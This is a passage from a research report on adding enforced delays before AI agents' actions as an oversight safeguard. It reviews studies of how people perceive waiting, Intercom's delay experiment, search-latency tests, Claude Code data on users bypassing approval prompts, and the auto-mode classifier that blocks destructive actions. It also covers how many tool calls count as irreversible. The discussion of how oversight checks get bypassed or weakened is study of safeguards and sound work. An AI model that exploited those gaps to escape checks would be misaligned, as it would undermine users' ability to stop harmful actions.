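In the first experiment, 266 people searched for the same flights on an imitation travel site and received the same results. Some got them instantly. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds while watching a progress bar, either alone or with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. People who saw the list rated the value of the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower the ratings in both groups, so the benefit came from the list, not the extra time.

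In the second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one, then chose between them. When the slow site listed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the shares were 42% and 23%. The display had a much clearer effect than the length of the wait. The effect of the length was not significant, and each group had only about 30 people, so the fall from 42% to 23% could be chance.

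The labor illusion doesn't explain Tan's result well. A pulsing cursor shows no work, so the closest comparison is the progress bar, and people who saw only that bar valued the service less as the wait grew. Some of Tan's participants apparently imagined the effort for themselves. The labor illusion also only partly explains the results with virtual characters. A thinking gesture displays effort, and it did make the wait feel shorter, but the labor illusion also predicts higher ratings for the character. The average ratings did rise slightly, and 54 participants may have been too few to confirm a small effect.

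People may also judge effort by how hard they think a task is. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people considered slow predictions from algorithms less accurate because they thought prediction should be easy for a computer. The same pause can look like thought before career advice but like a fault before a hotel receptionist's greeting.

Chen and colleagues also ran a much larger test with records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer to a repeated question. It chose at random whether to show the replay, which typically appeared within 0.3 seconds, or a new answer, which typically took 4.3 seconds and appeared gradually as the model wrote it.

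Replaying an answer, so that it appeared all at once, lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. Differences in wording can't explain the drop, because the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of the time when they unfolded and 29% when they were replayed. Visitors were also more likely to call the replayed version superficial or incorrect. The drop came partly from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still unfolding, but replays drew fewer approving reactions even when both answers were replays.

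This looks like a strong case of the labor illusion, although text that unfolds may also be easier to follow. But longer waits brought no detectable further benefit. In 324,029 conversations, heavy traffic made some new answers slower than others of the same length from the same model. The data rule out an advantage for slower answers in the vote of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

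That result doesn't directly contradict Tan's, because Tan varied how long a reply took to start. The site showed both answers only once both models had begun to write, so a visitor couldn't tell which had started late. The vote is therefore a better test of slow writing than of a slow start.

The same records show a drawback that Tan's experiment could easily have missed. Visitors asked a follow-up question in about 22% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered that chance by 1.3 percentage points. Across nearly 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from another collection, people were also less likely to continue after a slow reply. Chen and colleagues didn't assign these slowdowns at random, so the result depends on people not asking different kinds of questions at busy times. Still, it suggests that Tan's participants kept asking partly because they had tasks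 to finish, whereas visitors to a free website can simply stop.

### Waits of a minute while an agent works

A held action is more likely to come up in a task with many steps, where the user has already been waiting for some time. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied such waits in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, using commercial agents that build small web applications or generate video clips. The 16 participants, all from a large technology company, worked on two tasks for about 15 minutes each. They waited 119 times in total, with a median wait of just over a minute.

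With the ordinary interface, participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. They answered email, texted a partner or browsed lunch menus. The researchers didn't vary the length of the waits, so the study can't establish how much patience people lose with each extra second.

People who stayed to watch the agent had problems too. In interviews with 12 people who use agents daily, ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped an agent after noticing it "looking at the wrong folder". But the interviewees mostly found the agent's running record of its reasoning hard to follow, and one often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

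Pu and colleagues then tested Sidecar, a side panel that picks out decisions the agent has made without explicit instructions, suggests ideas to explore and lets the user ask questions while the agent works. With Sidecar, participants left the tab in only seven of 63 waits, although the waits were about as long as before. They noticed gaps in their own instructions but also reported a higher mental workload. People therefore seem more likely to stay when they have something specific to look at. The study planted no mistakes, so it did not test whether people would also cancel more of them.

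### From a late reply to a held action

These experiments give some reason to think that people will accept an occasional short hold. Almost a fifth of Tan's participants with the 20-second delay said they hadn't noticed any delay, and the longer waits didn't make the work feel harder. But participants sent only five or six prompts in the whole session, so the 20-second delay added only about two minutes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a selective delay that holds a few actions than about a uniform one.

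Users could miss a minute-long hold even while at the computer, since Pu's participants left the agent's tab during almost half of their waits with the ordinary interface. People may tolerate short holds partly because they barely notice them, which would also make short holds a poor safeguard.

The two waits also differ in what the user can check. Someone waiting for a chatbot's reply has nothing to check yet and gets something useful at the end, while someone whose finished email is held by the harness can already read it. Designers therefore can't use ratings of thoughtfulness or engagement to estimate how many wrong emails people would catch. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that is slightly more relevant, in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, but those people were still judging advice rather than a pending action.

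If people take a pause as a sign of careful thought, a hold could make them less careful. A user might assume that the agent is double-checking the recipient's address, and so read the email less closely. Tan and colleagues have a similar concern about slow answers, which people with little knowledge of a subject may trust too much. They recommend telling users when a system slows down on purpose. For a hold, the screen could display the recipient, the attachment, the seconds remaining and a cancel button. This would also use the more dependable part of the labor illusion, which is that people mind a wait less when they can see what it is for. The display shouldn't show the agent as still working, since only the user's own check is left to do.

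Unlike ordinary customers, people in a laboratory also have a reason to sit through a wait. Tests on live services, such as Intercom's trial of added delays, can measure how people react when they are free to leave.

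## Delays added to live services

Ordinary usage records can't show how a delay affects people, because slow moments differ from fast ones in other ways too. *A Provider-side View of Web Search Response Time* reports that results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, took longer to arrive in quiet hours than in busy ones, although the servers had less work. In quiet hours, more of the searches came from home connections, which were slower than office ones, and more were for leisure, which brought up pages that took longer to load. Any difference in behavior between slow and fast searches could therefore partly reflect who was searching and why.

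Companies avoid this problem with an A/B test. They slow down a random sample of users or conversations and leave the rest alone, so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in the delay.

### A slower customer-service agent

In late 2024, the software company Intercom, now called Fin, ran such a test on its AI agent, also called Fin, which answers customers' questions for other businesses. *Slower Feels Smarter* (Tabacof, 2025) describes the test, which Tabacof ran as a scientist at the company. Intercom added a delay of 5 seconds to 4% of conversations, 10 seconds to 3%, 15 seconds to 2% and 20 seconds to 1%, and left the other 90% unchanged.

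These shares kept the test within Fin's normal variation. The slowest 1% of replies already took at least 20 seconds longer than the median, so even the longest added delay would usually have looked like an ordinary slow reply. Intercom received no complaints that it could trace to the test. Fin was also slow without the added delays. The median wait for its first words was still 7 seconds in March 2025, after Intercom had made it faster.

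More customers seemed to leave during the longer waits, as Tabacof expected. Tabacof also expected the remaining customers to be less satisfied, but there was no sign of this. The resolution rate, the share of conversations Intercom counts as successfully handled, rose by up to 2 percentage points. Confirmed resolutions, in which the customer also says the last answer helped, rose by about 0.4 points with the longer delays. Negative feedback didn't increase and may have fallen. Satisfaction scores from a survey after the conversation showed no clear change.

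### When giving up counts as a success

Most of the rise came from "assumed" resolutions. Intercom assumes a problem is resolved if the customer receives an answer with sources, gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a human.

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot Fin why a shop charged her card twice, then closes the window after 20 seconds and calls the shop instead. Fin's answer arrives after she has left, but the conversation counts as resolved because she hasn't complained or asked the chatbot for a human. Tabacof acknowledges in a footnote that delivering an answer doesn't mean the customer saw it.

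A longer delay produced at most about 20 extra resolutions per 1,000 conversations, and customers said the answer had helped in only about four of those 20. The objection also applies more strongly to some of the other measures than to others.

| Measure | Change with longer delays | Could customers giving up explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed resolutions | Most of the overall rise of up to 2 points | Yes |
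| Confirmed resolutions | Up by about 0.4 points | Not directly, since someone who has left can't say the answer helped |
| Negative feedback | No increase, possibly a decrease | Yes, if annoyed customers left without answering |
| Satisfaction score | No clear change | Possibly, if the customers who stayed to answer were the more patient ones |

More people answered the satisfaction survey after longer delays, so the scores come from a different mix of customers. The average could therefore stay steady even if satisfaction rose or fell.

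The rise in confirmed resolutions is therefore the most interesting result, but it may not mean that people liked the answers more, because only feedback on the last answer counts. If a customer says that Fin's first answer helped, then asks a second question and gets a useless reply, the conversation isn't a confirmed resolution. It would have been one if the wait had put the customer off asking again. Chen and colleagues found that slow replies made follow-up questions less likely on a public chatbot site. Comparing the feedback on first answers alone would show whether this effect matters for Fin.

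Intercom ran two more experiments to confirm the result, which makes chance a less likely explanation even though the company tracks dozens of measures. In the first, it delayed Resolution Bot, an older and much faster product that doesn't use a language model. This tested the effect of delaying a service that is already fast, which the company couldn't do with Fin. The second used an unrelated change that happened to speed Fin up by two seconds. Intercom added a group that got the same change plus a two-second delay. Tabacof reports that all three experiments found similar results.

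He has since described the results more strongly. On The Experimentation Edge, a podcast about A/B testing, he says that slower replies made people answer surveys "with more happiness", though he also says the effect was "not that massive". In his written account, he reported no clear effect on satisfaction. The safest reading is that adding up to 20 seconds to a small share of conversations did no visible harm to customers who stayed, and may have made a few slightly happier with the answer.

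### Intercom's explanation and its interests

Tabacof's best guess is that a longer wait makes a reply seem more human, or as if more effort went into it. This is consistent with customers' complaints that Fin answers emails suspiciously fast. Tabacof also cites *Improved chatbot customer experience*, a post in which Chamomile AI recommends delaying a chatbot's reply for as long as a person would take to type it at 100 words a minute, which is 30 seconds for a 50-word answer. Chamomile AI suggests an A/B test of this idea but doesn't report one, and concedes that the pause may look like deception.

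In another Intercom experiment, confirmed resolutions fell slightly when Fin displayed a detailed status while it was "thinking". The labor illusion predicts a rise, because customers could see more of the work. Perhaps the display reminded them that they were talking to a machine. If so, customers liked the slow replies because they resembled a person typing, and an openly announced hold on an agent's action wouldn't have that appeal.

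Intercom also has a financial interest in the result, since it charges businesses for each resolution. A delay that made customers give up quietly could raise its income without helping anyone. Tabacof recognises this danger and says the company doesn't charge when a customer leaves after negative feedback, or when the conversation never got beyond a greeting. Neither rule covers a customer who gives up partway through without leaving feedback.

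Despite this incentive, Intercom made Fin faster. By March 2025 it had cut the median wait for the first words by 60% from its peak. Tabacof writes that the businesses paying for Fin might welcome a small rise in resolutions but would much rather give their customers the best possible experience. On the podcast he also says that a slow agent looks bad in a sales demonstration. A company can therefore lose buyers because of delays that don't bother users, and an A/B test on conversations wouldn't detect those lost sales.

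The results changed how Intercom tests other improvements. If a new version of Fin is both smarter and faster, the extra speed can lower its resolution rate and hide part of the benefit. In many such tests, the company now includes a third group that gets the new version at the old speed. Without that group, a team might reject a good change because it also made Fin faster.

### Slower search results

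About 15 years earlier, search companies had deliberately slowed their services and found that people used them less. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports experiments in which Google's servers paused for a fraction of a second before sending anything, after sending the top of the page, or after sending the advertisements.

| Where the pause fell | Added delay | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
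|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything | 50 ms | 4 weeks | None reported |
| Before anything | 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| After the top of the page | 200 ms | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After the top of the page | 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After the advertisements | 200 ms | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

The largest effect was about six fewer searches per thousand, but it grew over time. Among people who had the 400-millisecond delay from the start, searches fell by 0.44% in the first three weeks and 0.74% in the next three. In the five weeks after the delay ended, they still searched 0.21% less than the comparison group. Brutlag takes frequent searching as a sign of satisfaction, other things being equal, which is reasonable here because the groups differed only in how soon they saw their results.

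Microsoft found a larger effect on revenue. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-week test in which Bing delayed results by 100 milliseconds for 10% of users and by 250 milliseconds for another 10%. The longer delay reduced revenue by about 1.5% and clickthrough rate by 0.25%. In an earlier test, presented at a 2009 conference and reported in *The Cost of Latency*, a two-second slowdown reduced searches per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%.

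When Bing added a second to the loading time, users also took almost two seconds longer to respond, according to DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance*. Their attention had apparently wandered, and they needed time to refocus. If the same happened with agents, a hold would delay someone who is watching by more than the length of the hold itself.

Projecting these losses onto longer delays would be a mistake. Kohavi and colleagues estimated the effect at about 0.6% of revenue per 100 milliseconds and found that a straight line fit Bing's results well over the delays they tested. On that line, a two-second delay would cost 12% of revenue, almost three times the loss measured in the earlier test, and a 30-second delay would cost 180%, which is impossible. The search experiments show that very short delays can matter, but not how many users an agent would lose by making them wait half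 a minute.

### Two famous figures

Two claims of much larger effects often appear alongside these results, and Tabacof's post opens with both. One is that an extra half-second of delay cut Google's traffic by 20%, and the other is that every 100 milliseconds of delay cut Amazon's sales by 1%.

The Google claim comes from a talk by Marissa Mayer, then an executive there, about a test that increased the number of results on a page from ten to thirty. Traffic and revenue fell by 20% among the people who got the longer page, and Mayer blamed the extra half-second it took to load. Kohavi and colleagues doubt this, because Bing's tests suggest that half a second would reduce revenue by about 3% and clicks by 0.5%. They suspect that more of the fall came from the higher ratio of ordinary results to advertisements. When Bing showed 20 results instead of ten, adding one more advertisement made up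 for the lost revenue, even though it slowed the page slightly further.

The Amazon claim has a traceable source but no published evidence. Greg Linden, a former Amazon engineer, put the 1% figure on a slide in *Make Data Useful*, next to Google's 20%. He gave no method on the slide. In a passage reproduced in *The Cost of Latency*, he explains that Amazon delayed pages in steps of 100 milliseconds in A/B tests and saw "substantial and costly drops in revenue". So Amazon apparently ran an experiment, and 1% isn't far from the 0.6% that Microsoft measured at Bing. But Michálek (2025), a web performance consultant, points out that nobody outside Amazon knows how many people took part, how long the test lasted or how certain the result was. He dates the tests to around 2006 and thinks people should stop citing them.

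### Searchers and support customers

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to, because in both, some people responded to a delay by using the service less. Searchers made fewer searches, and more of Intercom's customers apparently left. The results differ mainly on what the remaining users thought, which the search companies didn't ask about.

Expectations probably explain part of the difference. Someone who types a query into Google expects an instant answer and can easily switch to another search engine. Someone with a billing problem usually has to deal with the company that sent the bill, and the alternative to using its AI agent is often a queue. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, a promotional page from the company whose Claude models Fin has used, says that Fin cut response times from 30 minutes to seconds.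 An extra 20 seconds is trivial compared with half an hour. Tabacof also argues that people expect an agent, unlike a search engine, to do some work before it answers.

Test design could account for much of the rest. Google slowed the same people down for weeks and counted how often they came back. Intercom assigned delays to single conversations, so a customer who got a slow one would probably get a normal one next time. Tabacof chose this design to spare customers repeated delays. But if customers gradually learned to avoid Fin and phone instead, as Google's users learned to search less, his test would have missed it. The added delay also averaged only one second across all conversations. Google's experiment is closer to a uniform delay on an agent that someone uses every day, while Intercom's is more informative about an occasional hold.

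Intercom's results mostly agree with the laboratory experiments on text. Tan's participants rated delayed answers as slightly more thoughtful, which fits Intercom's small rise in confirmed resolutions, although Chen and colleagues found no sign that answers got more votes after longer waits. Intercom's results conflict with Maslych's experiment, in which virtual characters seemed less competent after a silence of 6.5 seconds. Fin's customers waited longer than that without giving it lower ratings, but they were typing rather than talking.

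People may change how they search without noticing why, which makes search behaviour harder to compare with ratings. Linden (2009) remarks in *new google study on speed in search* that users would have found Google's delays difficult to perceive. In the laboratory study *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone had to compare delays of a quarter of a second with delays of several seconds to study whether people would say that one mock search engine was faster. A survey could therefore find no complaints about an agent's delays even while people gave the agent less to do, so an operator would also have to track usage over several weeks.

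Kohavi and colleagues describe a Microsoft experiment in which Bing delayed only some boxes on the right-hand side of the page, by 250 milliseconds. With almost 20 million users, they could detect no effect on any important measure, although the same delay to the whole page had reduced revenue by about 1.5%. People were reading the main results and didn't need the boxes yet. Similarly, an agent's email could be held while the user reads the finished report. The test suggests that the harm from a delay depends on whether the user needs the delayed part to continue, but a quarter-second delay can't show whether people would tolerate a minute's hold.

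## What agent users do when they must wait, and what they pay for speed

Fin's customers were waiting for an answer, but people who hand work to an agent wait for a whole series of actions. Companies and researchers have begun to record how long these waits last and what people do during them. The recorded waits all happen because the agent is busy or needs permission, not because a delay was enforced, so they are only indirect evidence of how users would respond to a hold.

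### How long agents work before they stop

The largest set of records comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides Claude Code's use into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months.

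The median mainly reflects how much work people hand over at a time, not how long they are willing to wait. Users interrupted only 5% to 9% of turns, so most turns ended because Claude had finished or had a question.

It does help to show how large a hold would be by comparison. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction set off around ten actions on average and that a typical session had about four turns. A 30-second blocking hold on every action would add five minutes to a ten-action turn and 20 minutes to a session of four such turns. If the harness held only one action in 100, the same session would lose 12 seconds on average. (A 45-second turn probably has fewer than ten actions, because a few very long turns raise the average.)

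In late September 2025, one agent turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, although it then fell somewhat. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth and didn't jump with new model releases, which suggests that users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious. Some people will therefore let an agent run for three quarters of an hour. The records don't show whether they watched, took a break or worked on something else, and we can learn little from these figures about the other 999 turns in every thousand.

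Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that the median Claude Code turn lasts one minute and the longest turn in a thousand lasts 94 minutes. The data come from companies that track their software teams with Jellyfish's products. One minute is the lowest value the report's formula can produce, so the true median may be shorter. Jellyfish also found that long runs include a lot of idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

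The interruptions are closer to a measure of impatience. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or correct it. Another 17% happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". That category combines three complaints, since an agent that hangs has stopped working and an agent that does too much may be working quickly.

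The 17% is also a share of interruptions, not of turns. If it applies equally to new and experienced users, they ended between 0.9% and 1.5% of turns over this kind of complaint. But impatient users can also open another tab, give the agent a smaller task next time or stop using it, and none of those would count as an interruption. So the figure can't show how many seconds people will tolerate.

Businesses that build agents for their own staff or customers often accept long waits. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of agents in regular use were allowed minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no explicit limit. Of 20 agents studied in detail, 15 could work without anyone waiting for them, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. The developers compared these agents with staff who took about ten times as long. The other five, such as voice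 agents, had to respond in real time.

In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers of large companies' production software usually gave agents small tasks, which one participant said took a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Runs of 15 to 25 minutes were mostly for prototypes or came from advanced users. A one-minute hold could therefore double the wait for small tasks on production software, where a mistake would do the most damage.

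### How people spend the wait

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found from screen recordings of 44 programming tasks that developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI output. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, and another passed the time on Twitter. Those tools are now old, and agents have since taken on longer jobs.

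Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily agent users in 2026. During waits, 11 of them switched to other work and seven turned to their phones or social media. Part of the problem was that they couldn't plan, because an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", as one user said. An enforced delay has a fixed length, so a countdown could at least remove that uncertainty.

Switching tasks while waiting can also break a user's focus. Participants in *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how people read code as an AI system produces it, said they were bored and irritated when the code appeared too slowly. One switched to another tab or a paper nearly every time, even though he thought it was much better to stay focused on one task.

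Some developers fill the wait by starting more agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who often run several coding agents at once, and they consistently gave waiting for a single agent as a reason. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. One described running five or six and almost constantly answering their questions or redirecting them, which felt like coding full-time again. For these developers, a hold on one agent wastes little time because another agent usually needs attention. The researchers recruited people with extensive experience working this way, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

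A busy supervisor is also more likely to miss a hold. The interviewees sometimes didn't notice that an agent had stalled or needed input. Missing a hold is more serious than missing an approval prompt, because the action goes through rather than just being delayed.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In an experiment with 16 developers, participants completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool than without it. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. A similar display might help people notice held actions without helping them decide which ones to cancel.

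Some agents run while their users are asleep. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has research agents work overnight and return proposed code changes for review by morning. A request for permission at 1 a.m. could leave such an agent idle until morning, whereas a one-minute delay would barely slow it but would give no protection.

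### When users remove the safeguard

Approval prompts provide the best evidence of what happens when people find a safeguard slow. At the time of the February study, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

This suggests that people become less willing to approve every step as they gain experience, but the heaviest users may have wanted automatic approval from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool would have left long before then. The figure could also reflect growing trust in the agent rather than dislike of waiting.

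Experienced users still supervised Claude, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, although harder tasks could also lead to more interruptions. A user who is watching can stop an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but has little chance of stopping a deletion that takes one second, which is the kind of action where a hold is most useful.

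By August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It also found that 62% of users had at some point used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that run on their computer. Users approved 97% of the prompts that appeared.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. If 99 in 100 requested actions are harmless, a careful user should approve more than 97% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they didn't agree to everything. A plan gives the user something to disagree with, and plans come up less often than requests to run routine commands.

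Surveys suggest that at least some of the approvals are a habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests:

- 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.
- 33.6% skimmed them.
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.
- 20.6% approved by default.

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. He sometimes bypassed permissions from the start. Another, with three hours left to deliver some code, said he wouldn't read anything and would just test the result. Time pressure therefore weakens users' oversight of agents when mistakes may be most likely.

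*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who reviewed code carefully and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did it more often than those who didn't, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents.

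Many users still want some protection. In the same survey, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval. These answers can be consistent with Anthropic's figures, since a developer may require approval on a company's live system but bypass it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage. The surveys also rely on self-reports, whereas Anthropic counted sessions.

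People seem to pay more attention when the stakes are higher, which favours selective safeguards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges more carefully than other requests. But 21% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often gave approval without close review even when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files. The share was 36% for access to the internet or outside tools.

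Anthropic responded to the unread prompts by hiding most of them. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A selective delay would hold nearly the same actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

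According to Anthropic, auto mode users among its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. Approval prompts may not explain the difference, because these customers chose the mode, and those who choose it may already use agents most or have the most suitable work. The pull requests could also be smaller or worse. Anthropic gives no details of how it made the comparison, and it was promoting its own product. A fair estimate would require assigning the mode at random and measuring the value of the finished work.

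According to the same announcement, Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission prompts were tiring its engineers and pushing them to bypass the checks entirely. A slow safeguard can therefore leave people without protection from the few actions that most need checking.

In the earlier example of a 200-call run, holding every call for a minute prevented about $14 of losses on average, and holding only the two riskiest calls prevented $10. If 29% of users switched off the uniform delay and everyone kept the selective one, the two would prevent about the same amount of harm. If more than 29% switched off the uniform delay, the selective one would prevent more.

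Nobody knows whether 29% is realistic for delays. A quarter of Claude Code sessions bypassed approval prompts, but people might keep delays on longer because they don't have to click anything. They might also turn delays off sooner, because a one-minute hold always takes a minute, while clicking through a prompt takes a second. An employer can lock the setting, but some staff may then do the work with another tool.

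### The price of an hour saved

People can also pay to wait less. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced "fast mode", which runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast for a higher price per token. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude* that Opus 4.6 normally cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Fast mode cost six times as much, $30 and $150, but was half price until 16 February. GitHub's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 is now in preview* gives a multiplier of 30 after the promotion, but it applied to a subscriber's allowance of "premium requests", so it isn't comparable with the token price.

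The price then fell sharply. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 lists fast mode at $10 and $50 for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and $8 and $40 for the newer Opus 5.5.

To turn this into a price for time, suppose a job requires 1 million input tokens and 240,000 output tokens. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 33.9 to 46.8 output tokens per second for coding agents. At 40 per second, the model would take 100 minutes to write its output. At 2.5 times that speed, it would take 40 minutes, so fast mode would save an hour. The job costs $11 at Opus 4.6's ordinary price.

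| Fast mode | Price per million tokens, input and output | Cost of the job | Extra cost over $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, launch offer | $15 and $75 | $33 | $22 |
| Opus 4.6, after the offer | $30 and $150 | $66 | $55 |
| Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, November | $10 and $50 | $22 | $11 |
| Opus 5.5, November | $8 and $40 | $17.60 | $6.60 |

Saving an hour therefore cost $55 in late February. By November it cost about $7, if Opus 5.5 had the same ordinary price as Opus 4.6. Even if it didn't, the extra cost can't have exceeded the full $17.60, so the price of saving an hour fell by at least two thirds.

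These figures assume that fast mode reaches its maximum speed. If the model ran only 1.5 times as fast, the job would finish 33 minutes sooner instead of 60, and an hour saved would have cost $99 in February. The example also leaves out charges for rereading stored text, which can be large in a long session. Fast mode speeds up only the model's writing, so tests, downloads and enforced holds take as long as before.

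Providers also offer discounts to customers who can wait. When OpenAI and Anthropic introduced batch processing in 2024, both charged half their ordinary price for requests that could take up to 24 hours, though current terms may differ. That discount would save $5.50 on the example job, so a customer who accepts it values getting the result up to a day sooner at less than that.

Batch discounts show that some bulk work can wait, but they don't show that agent users would accept long waits between actions. A batch suits work such as sorting 10,000 emails, where no request depends on another. An agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next. If each of 200 calls could take a day, the run could last more than six months.

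Nobody can work out what a typical user would pay from the list price without knowing how many people bought at each price. Someone who buys an hour for $55 presumably values it at $55 or more, and someone who declines values it at less or doubts that the mode will save an hour. The price also depends on Anthropic's costs, spare capacity and competitors. It fell by nearly three quarters in nine months, and users' time surely didn't lose that much value.

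Many users can't decide for themselves whether to pay for speed. Anthropic turns fast mode off by default for Team and Enterprise customers, so engineers can't buy it until someone in charge enables it. Subscribers pay for it on top of their plan, even when they have unused allowance left. An engineer's not buying fast mode may therefore reflect the company's budget more than the engineer's willingness to wait.

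The same documentation recommends fast mode for live debugging, quick rounds of changes and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Delays cost less when nobody is sitting there waiting, so using a single price for waiting time would overstate their cost in unattended runs and understate it in attended ones.

The prices are still a rough check on the earlier calculations, which assumed that a minute's wait costs $1. The February price works out to 92 cents a minute, and the November price for Opus 5.5 to about 11 cents. If, as before, one action in 200 is wrong and someone stops one mistake in five, a one-minute hold at 11 cents is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds about $110, instead of $1,000. That would justify holding more actions, but only for users whose time is worth no more than the price of fast mode. A programmer who earns $60 an hour and does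 nothing else during the hold still loses $1 a minute.

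## How many actions a selective delay would hold, and how much harm it would cover

A selective delay keeps agents fast only if the harness holds few actions. Anthropic (2026) classed 0.8% of the tool calls in a large sample as irreversible. But when Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, applied a rule based on reversibility to recordings of agents at work, the rule would have stopped 22% of the harmless calls.

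In the earlier example, a 200-call run takes ten minutes without delays. Holding 0.8% of the calls for 30 seconds each adds less than a minute on average. Holding 22% of them adds almost 22 minutes, which more than triples the run time.

### Why the two rates differ

The studies counted different things. Anthropic had Claude look for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi's rule also stops actions that can be undone with further work, such as creating a database table, which the agent could later delete. This explains only part of the gap, because a narrower rule in the same study, limited to high-severity actions, still stopped 12% of harmless calls.

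The agents also did different work. Anthropic sampled 998,481 calls made through its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to its models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and a coding agent may read and edit files dozens of times before it does anything lasting. Anthropic also picked individual calls at random instead of whole runs, so long runs contribute more calls to its sample. Waghmare and Sufi's harmless runs averaged seven calls. About 96% of those calls came from simulated customer service, where a task often ends with a change to a booking, an order or an account.

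| Simulated work | Harmless calls | Calls stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 127 | 6 | 5% |
| Airline customer service | 1,678 | 332 | 20% |
| Retail customer service | 3,591 | 776 | 22% |
| Telecom customer service | 3,121 | 711 | 23% |
| Office work | 101 | 24 | 24% |
| Banking | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Workplace chat | 116 | 47 | 41% |

Four of these rates rest on few calls, but the spread is plausible, because an agent that compares hotels mostly reads, while an agent in a workplace chat often sends things to other people. *Revisable by Design* defines a "reversibility ratio" for each task. The ratio depends on the tools available, so an operator can know it before the run starts. It would help the operator roughly forecast the number of holds, although the actual number also depends on how often the agent uses each tool.

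Neither study had independent people label the calls. Claude labelled Anthropic's sample, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying records. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests. Waghmare and Sufi classified the 106 tools in their recordings themselves.

An operator of a coding agent should therefore expect a share closer to 0.8%, and an operator of a customer-service agent a share closer to 22%. The 0.8% figure is too low for a full selective delay, which would also hold costly or externally visible actions that someone could reverse. Applying the 22% figure to a 200-call run assumes that long runs have the same mix of actions as seven-call runs, which nobody has tested.

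### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what someone could restore or make up for if the action succeeded but turned out to be a mistake. The examples in the table are tools they tested. Several come from Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project's files.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
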